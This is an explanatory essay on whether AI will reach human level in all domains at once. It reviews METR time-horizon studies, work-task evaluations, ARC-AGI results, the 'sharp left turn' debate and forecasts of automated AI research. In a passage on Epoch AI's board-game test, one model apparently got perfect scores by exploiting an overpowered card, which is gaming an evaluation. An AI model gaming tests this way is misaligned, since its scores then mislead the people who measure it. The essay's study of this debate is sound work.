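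### Thinking that people don't write down

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) offers an explanation for many of the gaps. Models learn from what people write and record, but most of the thinking behind it goes unrecorded. A published proof omits the failed approaches and the moment when the mathematician began to suspect a mistake. The paper's title refers to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and common sense.

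Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code for displaying a board and dragging pieces, but they usually included illegal positions. In one application, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Its code had imported a chess library that could have tested whether the positions were legal. A novice programmer might have struggled to code the board, but would at least have tried the finished application. Mineault and colleagues concede that newer models may not make this mistake.

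Their statistical evidence concerns how success falls as tasks get longer. If a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about 0.32 times as long as those it completes 50% of the time. This ratio is about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people. The lower ratio means that people's success falls much more slowly on long tasks, as one would expect if they notice mistakes and recover from them. If success follows a Weibull curve, a common type of survival curve, then on tasks ten times as long as those each completes half the time, people would succeed about 21% of the time and models about 3%.

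Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the length of task that the best model could complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed about the same. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models got better by making fewer mistakes per step, without getting much better at recovering from them. If so, two closely related abilities improved at very different rates. The human ratio may be misleading, though. It comes from a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do on its own. METR has said that many people in the study failed for reasons that don't apply to models, which could make people's success seem to depend less on task length than it does.

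Missing data plausibly explains weak metacognition, but fixed weights are enough to explain the gap in memory. Mineault and colleagues also rely on a ranking of abilities that partly reflects how much AI researchers have explored each one. That ranking puts visual perception in the top tier, but GPT-5 got only 4 of the 10 points for visual processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' broader test. If missing data is the explanation, pretraining on more of the same text won't make the thresholds converge. Mineault and colleagues recommend training on new kinds of data, such as eye movements, brain activity and recordings of people thinking aloud.

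### Are work tasks more alike?

The best evidence that human level is similarly hard to reach across domains comes from ordinary work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) wrote about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of jobs, and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work made more than 60,000 ratings of the answers, from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Across all the models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

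Mertens and colleagues found that AI progress comes as a "rising tide" that gradually improves many tasks, rather than in "crashing waves" that suddenly make a narrow group of tasks possible. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on tasks of all lengths from 5 minutes to 24 hours, and the gains were similar in most kinds of job.

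The differences between kinds of job were fairly small. Models did worst on legal tasks, with 49.8% success, and best on the written tasks of installation, maintenance and repair workers, with 69.0%. At 8 to 10 points a year, the 19-point gap equals about two years of progress. If effective compute grew about twelvefold a year, it would grow about 144-fold in two years, much less than Davidson's estimate of 10,000-fold for cognitive work as a whole.

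The choice of tasks explains some of that difference. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, so they left out much of the work that is hardest for AI. They also limited answers to 700 words and put all the necessary information in the request, which excluded tasks that depend on using software or on a series of conversations. Models therefore didn't have to remember earlier meetings or work out what a customer wanted but hadn't said.

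If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most of the tasks in this group acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The best models would then have taken more than five years to go from succeeding on a bit over half of the tasks to succeeding on nearly all of them. So even within this group, AI would improve at most kinds of work together but slowly, which isn't the pattern that joint crossing predicts.

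The breadth of the gains may not come from pretraining either. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount. But Mertens and colleagues found that large models had a clear advantage over small ones on short tasks and only a modest one on long tasks. Newer models differ from older ones in their algorithms, data and post-training as well as in scale, so their even gains may not come from scale alone.

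### Similar growth from different levels

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports much larger differences between domains. METR estimated models' time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human professional.

On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every 2 to 6 months. When operating a computer through its screen or web pages, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as quickly. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

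Similar growth rates might suggest that AI will reach human level in these domains together, but when the starting levels differ, the same growth rate keeps the crossings apart. The delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

If one horizon is 64 times longer than another and both double every 4 months, the shorter one needs six doublings, or 24 months, to reach the level where the longer one started. The delay stays at 24 months as long as both keep doubling at that rate. Suppose the programming horizon starts at 100 minutes and the computer-use horizon is 64 times shorter. By the time models can do 100-minute computer-use tasks, they can do programming tasks that take a person 107 hours, or nearly three working weeks. This calculation fits METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind programming.

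The gap between domains widens when their growth rates differ. A horizon that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half. The ratio between them therefore grows more than fivefold each year.

METR cautions that any single benchmark gives a noisy result. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, reports that 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Better clicking alone could therefore have removed much of the delay, although this might not explain why models also did badly on the other benchmark, WebArena. A horizon also doesn't measure human level, because a long horizon may be impressive in one domain and ordinary in another. For video understanding, METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon because the models found longer videos barely more difficult.

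METR also studied very few domains in which AI was far behind, so it couldn't tell whether AI tends to catch up in them or stay behind. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and it notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of managers and nurses.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both imply that models take roughly a year to reach the same success rate on tasks ten times longer, about 13 months at METR's 4-month doubling time and 9 months at the 2.7-month doubling time that Mertens and colleagues estimated. But success falls about four times as steeply with task length in METR's original study as in Mertens and colleagues' data. Models therefore go from usually failing to usually succeeding much faster on METR's tasks, which are mostly programming and research problems with definite answers.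 With a similar delay between shorter and longer tasks, these faster transitions overlap less.

### When did AI pass people?

The table below shows when AI passed several human baselines. These baselines range from ordinary people to the best in the world, so the dates don't show when AI finished crossing the whole human range.

| Skill | Human baseline | When AI reached or passed it |
|---|---|---|
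| Recognising objects in photographs | 94.9%, one practised person | 2015 |
| Chess | 2882, the highest human rating | 2006 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 65%, specialists with PhDs | September 2024, with about 78% |
| Competition mathematics | Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025, with 35 of 42 points |
| Unfamiliar abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 62% of people's attempts | Between January and August 2026, with about 92% |
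| Research mathematics | No proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 | November 2026 |

The photograph and chess dates come from the AI Impacts histories and are for specialised programs. OpenAI published the science score for its o1 model. Margondai and colleagues report the specialists' science score, the competition mathematics figures, and the figures for people's attempts at the puzzles. The 2026 puzzle score comes from *August 2026* (2026), a guide to AI models by the marketing agency Green Flag Digital.

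The last row is the clearest case of AI going beyond what people had managed. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it while working with the AI model Claude, and released the proof on 20 November (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified that it was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A mathematician and an AI share credit for the proof, but mathematicians had tried without AI for more than 160 years.

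Comparing science questions with puzzles is the most direct test of whether human level is equally hard to reach in every domain. OpenAI's o1 outscored PhD specialists on science questions in September 2024, and a newer model, o3, reached 87.7% that December. When the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, the best models scored under 5%. People succeeded in 62% of more than 13,000 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. AI had therefore passed experts in one domain while it was still far below ordinary people in another, which shouldn't happen if human level were equally hard to reach in both.

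The gap then closed quickly, with at most 23 months between the two crossings. Effective compute would have grown about 117-fold in that time at the usual rate. Margondai and colleagues estimate that AI has often taken one to two years to go from well below expert level to expert level on a benchmark, so the delay between these domains was about as long as a single crossing. But a table of completed crossings gives only a minimum for how far apart crossings are, because it leaves out every skill in which AI is still behind.

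Different models also lead on similar tests. According to Green Flag Digital, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Opus 5 was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that require players to deal with novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Even reasoning about unfamiliar problems therefore involves several skills, and AI does not pass people in all of them at once.

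### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Ten days before the Riemann proof came out, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there was a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research measure the wrong kind of task. In their first experiments, they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

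The contrast with mathematics fits their view. Alpöge and Claude could use Lean to check each step of a proof, but no program can check whether a research question is worth asking or whether an experiment answers it. AI was therefore still below the level of human experts at open-ended research in November 2026, as it was at much of the office work in Hong's trial that month. AI also remains behind humans at learning continually from experience. Margondai and colleagues report that models in use still tend to lose old knowledge when developers update them with new material.

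It is less certain that the gap is growing. The rejected papers show how good the agents were at one time, and reviewers reject many papers by human researchers too. METR found similar growth rates in most domains, but nearly all its evidence came from benchmarks that are easy to score, so it can't settle the question. Most of the tasks that Mertens and colleagues used had no single right answer, and models still improved on them by 8 to 10 points a year, which is evidence that progress on open-ended work hasn't stalled, at least when the tasks are short and come with all the necessary information. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiments regularly with newer models. If the gap stays constant, AI will reach human level in open-ended research some fixed time after it does so in checkable work, and a growing gap would make that delay longer.

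## Could a different kind of learner still cross everywhere at once?

Someone who believes AI will reach human level in all domains at once can accept all the evidence that today's models are uneven and reply that these models aren't the general learner the argument is about. On this view, language models have picked up thousands of separate skills from human text but lack whatever lets a person enter an unfamiliar field and master it. An AI that had this ability would surpass people in most domains at about the same time, regardless of how GPT-5 performed.

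A defender who dismisses the weaknesses of pretrained models as irrelevant can't also cite their breadth as evidence. These models were the best real example of one learner that improves at many things. Without them, the case for crossing everywhere at once rests on theory and a single precedent, the human species.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, described such a learner in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It probably wouldn't need training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving for rocket engineering. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn". He mainly worries that the AI's good behaviour would not carry over along with its abilities, but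 his prediction about abilities doesn't depend on that worry.

Soares expects abilities to spread because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares the logic behind those lessons to the laws of arithmetic. Someone who has learned to add can total apples, sheep or debts, and a system that starts to pick up the general lessons should likewise improve at a wide range of tasks. Soares thinks it needn't get very far to be impressive, since human thinking is fairly disorderly too. He doesn't assume that the AI redesigns itself. He points out that people far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

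This is the shared-structure argument with a sudden start added, and it has the same gap, since good reasoning doesn't supply the knowledge specific to a field. Soares also admits that his essay mostly summarises his view rather than arguing for it.

### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis gives more of an argument in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He thinks general intelligence is binary, so a system either has it or doesn't. His model is Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A calculator that only adds and multiplies can't, but it could if its designer let it store results and choose its next step based on them. A small addition to the design therefore greatly expands what the machine can do.

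Ruthenis believes people have a similar universal ability, which lets them build a mental model of any system. They do so partly by bundling many details into one concept, as when a chess player sees a long series of moves as a strategy. He argues that any mind has to do this to cope with a world much larger than itself, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will meet.

Ruthenis doubts that language models can do this. If a user writes that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, a model outputs 2, although that word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a procedure for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name. He thinks its more sophisticated answers come from more abstract procedures with more blanks, and that it can't create a new procedure once training has ended. On this account, models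 seem general because their training supplied a procedure for nearly every subject people write about.

The comparison with computers doesn't show that a universal learner would reach human level in every domain at once. Turing-completeness concerns what a machine can do with unlimited time and memory. A home computer from the 1980s and a modern supercomputer both have it, but only the supercomputer can forecast tomorrow's weather in time. Reaching human level in a domain depends on speed and quality, so a universal learner could need far more compute to match people in geometry than in law. Ruthenis grants that minds with general intelligence differ in working memory, in the resources they give to it and in their skill at using it. He even allows for a "weak" general AI that mostly relies on its old specialised procedures.

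He expects this weak stage to be very short or easy to miss. Developers already train models with much more compute than general intelligence should require, so once they discover how to produce it, a model might rise far above human level within a few steps of a single training run. The model would then cross human level in every domain at once, provided that the same missing part had been holding it back everywhere. If models are poor at vision because they have seen too few images and poor at nursing because nurses write little down, adding one part wouldn't fix both.

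### From hand axes to nuclear plants

The evidence that one missing part can matter so much comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky set it out in 2021 in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress. The argument, as the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano records it, goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting other people.
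2. It never selected anyone for nuclear physics, chemistry or metallurgy.
3. People can nevertheless do all three, and they combine them to build nuclear plants, while chimpanzees can do none of them.
4. Evolution had time to add only a fairly small number of genes after the human and chimpanzee lines separated.
5. A small change to a brain that suited a chimpanzee's life must therefore be able to open up many new domains together.

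"There are in fact ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once," Yudkowsky wrote. AI developers could come across one too. He thought GPT-3's breadth was "weirdly shallow" because it had learned a huge number of surface patterns without the deeper ability that even a chimpanzee has.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* estimates that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first step changed fairly little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The human line evolved over about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though the essay calls this comparison very forced.

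The human precedent is good evidence that one set of changes can make a species able to learn many things, but much weaker evidence that the species then becomes good at them all at the same time. Soares points out that machines built by humans now beat every animal at airspeed, altitude and carrying cargo, but people had boats that could carry more than any animal thousands of years before anyone flew. Ruthenis himself notes that modern humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilisations. Humans gained the potential for physics, medicine and law at about the same time, then developed each field separately and at very different speeds. An AI could develop these abilities much faster, especially in fields where people have already written down what they know, but the human case doesn't show that the delays between fields would disappear.

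### Was evolution even trying?

Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee argument in *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to pass on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a long time, until some happened to help an animal survive. AI developers constantly select for usefulness. They should adopt each simple improvement soon after it becomes possible, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

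Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A normal company would have been selling from the start, so it would never see such a jump.

Yudkowsky agreed that progress towards generality should look somewhat different when people aim for it. But he thought Christiano had shown only that the circumstances differ, without explaining why the new circumstances should make progress smooth.

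The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised Christiano's answer, partly because he doubts that evolution had neglected anything. Culture may be of little use until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through 9 learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through 19. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable, even if selection had favoured culture all along. Developers could see a similar jump even while doing all they can to make AI useful. A commenter replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

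Ngo also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book, *Perceptrons*, appeared in 1969. Developers may train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the results generalise, which would leave other abilities neglected, as chimpanzees' ability to do science was.

Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which supports this second doubt. The doubt makes a sudden jump in some neglected ability more plausible. But the jump would reach most domains only if they all depended on that ability, so Ngo's criticism weakens Christiano's case for smooth progress without showing that AI would reach human level in every domain at once. Ngo moved only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

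### Brains or culture?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human jump without any sudden change in brains. Nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die, and only slow genetic change carries over to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn through language and teaching. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one step for evolution. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

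In Pope's account, individual brains kept improving smoothly, but their learning began to accumulate across generations instead of being lost. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their compute into training large models, and those models learn from the knowledge human culture has built up. Pope also thinks human abilities became broad because science and teaching kept widening what each generation could learn from. If so, an AI shouldn't suddenly become good at many new domains unless its training data expand to cover them.

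Culture can't be the full explanation, since chimpanzees raised among people don't learn algebra. Learning from a culture also requires a brain that is capable of it. But Pope's explanation fits the timing better, because people have come to master far more subjects over the last few thousand years while their genes have changed little.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, objects that a culture must select good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data and no computer to check their proofs, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. An AI can use Lean to check formal proofs, but not to judge ideas in law, military strategy or running a business. According to the review, human judgement works in any domain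 and can improve with practice. Publicly available models at the time could judge ideas to some extent, but they couldn't keep updating their permanent knowledge based on those judgements.

This is probably the best description of what a general learner would need. The review also raises the good objection that people seem to make little progress in fields where experience doesn't correct them, such as moral philosophy. Its answer is that this is partly true but overstated. To the extent that it is true, an AI with humanlike judgement would also advance unevenly, getting further in fields with clear evidence. People would be easier to match in the other fields because they perform poorly there, but nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out.

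### What might today's models lack?

Learning from a few examples and learning continually after release both come up repeatedly in these arguments. Models improved on tests of both in 2026, which gives some idea of whether progress on either one improves performance in many domains at once.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles test whether someone can work out a new rule from a few examples, and the best models have gone from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. If this ability were all the models had lacked, they should also have caught up with people in most of their other weak areas. But in November they were still behind human experts at open-ended research and much office work. A defender of the idea could answer that developers trained for this kind of puzzle without giving their models a general ability to learn from few examples. That may be right, but then a high score on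 such a test isn't enough to establish that a model has the general ability.

Learning after release could have a larger effect on joint crossing, because a model's starting level would matter less. Suppose an AI scores 20 points below a competent worker in one job and 60 points below in another, and gains 10 points from each day of practice. It reaches the worker's level after two days in the first job and six in the second, so it gets to human level in both within a week, even though the original model's thresholds for the two jobs may be far apart. The gap would stay wide if practice helped in only one job, or if useful feedback in the second job came only once a month.

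Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. Models received the rules, played the opening part up to 30 times and could take notes between attempts. In July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with practice.

The models' play shows that they had learned little. In each round, threats can remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. They also tried few of the possible decks, though a strong deck can earn twice as many points as a weak one. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by their training.

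Results changed within months. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which lists that researcher's work, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts in an October update by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* gives more convincing evidence, reporting that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

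Some language models can therefore now learn from practice, but it's still unclear whether this improves performance in many domains together. Epoch AI chose the game as a stand-in for learning a new job, but also thought focused training could raise scores on this and similar games. Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short in Hong's office-work trial, so learning from practice at a game hadn't brought it to a professional standard in that work. The trial didn't measure how much it would have improved after doing the same job ten times, which a defender would want to know.

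### AI that repairs AI

AI could also reach human level in most domains at nearly the same time just by becoming very good at AI research. Thousands of automated researchers could then look for domains where models were weak, write training problems for those domains, build better graders and design new parts, such as a working long-term memory. Pope rejects the analogy with evolution but names AI research by AI as one way a fast takeoff could still happen. He expects the change to be less abrupt than the one culture brought about in humans.

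Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published a forecast of this kind, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. They work with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Their first milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when an AI company would rather have the AI systems and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think AI will likely reach this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they put the chance of that before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

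They used several methods. Extrapolating recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from reports of how much AI speeds up researchers' work gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they assume that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months before they made this forecast, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

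The figure of 1.7 comes from a METR study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's combined score on a set of tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. With other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the forecasters' 1.7. METR stressed that the 80% was very uncertain, and the public report leaves out the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

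Faster research can shorten the delays between crossings. METR's two-year delay between programming and computer use would shrink to 14 months if research went 1.7 times as fast, and to about ten weeks if it went ten times as fast. The crossings would be closer together in time but just as far apart in effective compute. Automated researchers could also reduce the gap in compute by fixing what holds a domain back, and only this would bring AI closer to crossing human level in every domain at once.

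The evidence for such repairs is weaker than the evidence for faster progress. Most of the tests in METR's study have answers that a computer can check, so rising scores on them don't show that AI is catching up in its weak domains. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models hadn't seen. Using thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This was only one technique, and AI can speed up research a lot by writing code and running experiments while people supply the main ideas. But repairing many different weaknesses would probably take new ideas too.

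Another experiment tested whether language models could improve agents that play the ARC-AGI-3 games by rewriting their harnesses, or surrounding software. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports that the new harnesses did better on the games used to develop them. On games held back for testing, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4. Because that interval includes zero, the changes may not have helped on unfamiliar games at all.

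Some weaknesses would also take time to repair, however good the researchers were. If learning to judge suppliers takes ten rounds of deals, each building on the last, and each round takes a month, the process takes ten months. Automated researchers might shorten it with simulations, but these would have to accurately model how suppliers behave, which the AI hasn't yet learned to predict.

If the forecast came true, AI might pass people in law, nursing and vision within a year or so of each other, and someone looking back might wrongly conclude that the pretraining argument had been right. In this scenario, AI masters AI research while it is still behind people elsewhere, and the other domains catch up because researchers, human or automated, work on them. The difference matters in practice because keeping AI out of AI research would delay the automated route, but it wouldn't stop AI from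 reaching human level everywhere at once if scaling up pretraining were enough to cause that.

### What should each side expect to see?

The claim that models lack some crucial ingredient is hard to test if nobody says beforehand how to recognise that ingredient. Ruthenis concedes that it is very difficult to tell from the outside whether a system below superhuman level has general intelligence. Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, could change his mind, but he can't specify those levels in advance.

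A fairer test would focus on a particular kind of learning, such as learning from practice. Researchers could choose a dozen kinds of work that leave few records, write private tasks for each, and give models and people the same instructions and number of attempts. They could then run each model again without letting it retain anything between attempts. The difference between the two runs would show how much the model gained from practice, separately from what it knew at the start.

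Defenders of the reply should expect large gains in nearly all of these domains without any new training data for them, with the biggest gains where the model started furthest behind. For example, a model that starts out beating 90%, 50% and 5% of people in three kinds of work might end up beating more than 95% in all three. Critics should expect the gains to depend on how quickly each task gives feedback and how closely it resembles something in the training data, so the same model might finish at 97%, 65% and 10%. If automated AI research closes the gaps, it should close them first where researchers direct their efforts and get results quickly, and later in work such as nursing.

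A result like the first would be a serious problem for critics, because Pope's account implies that broad gains are unlikely without broader data. The second would be strong evidence that practice is not the missing ingredient, though a defender could still propose another one. Soares admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance warning has already arrived.
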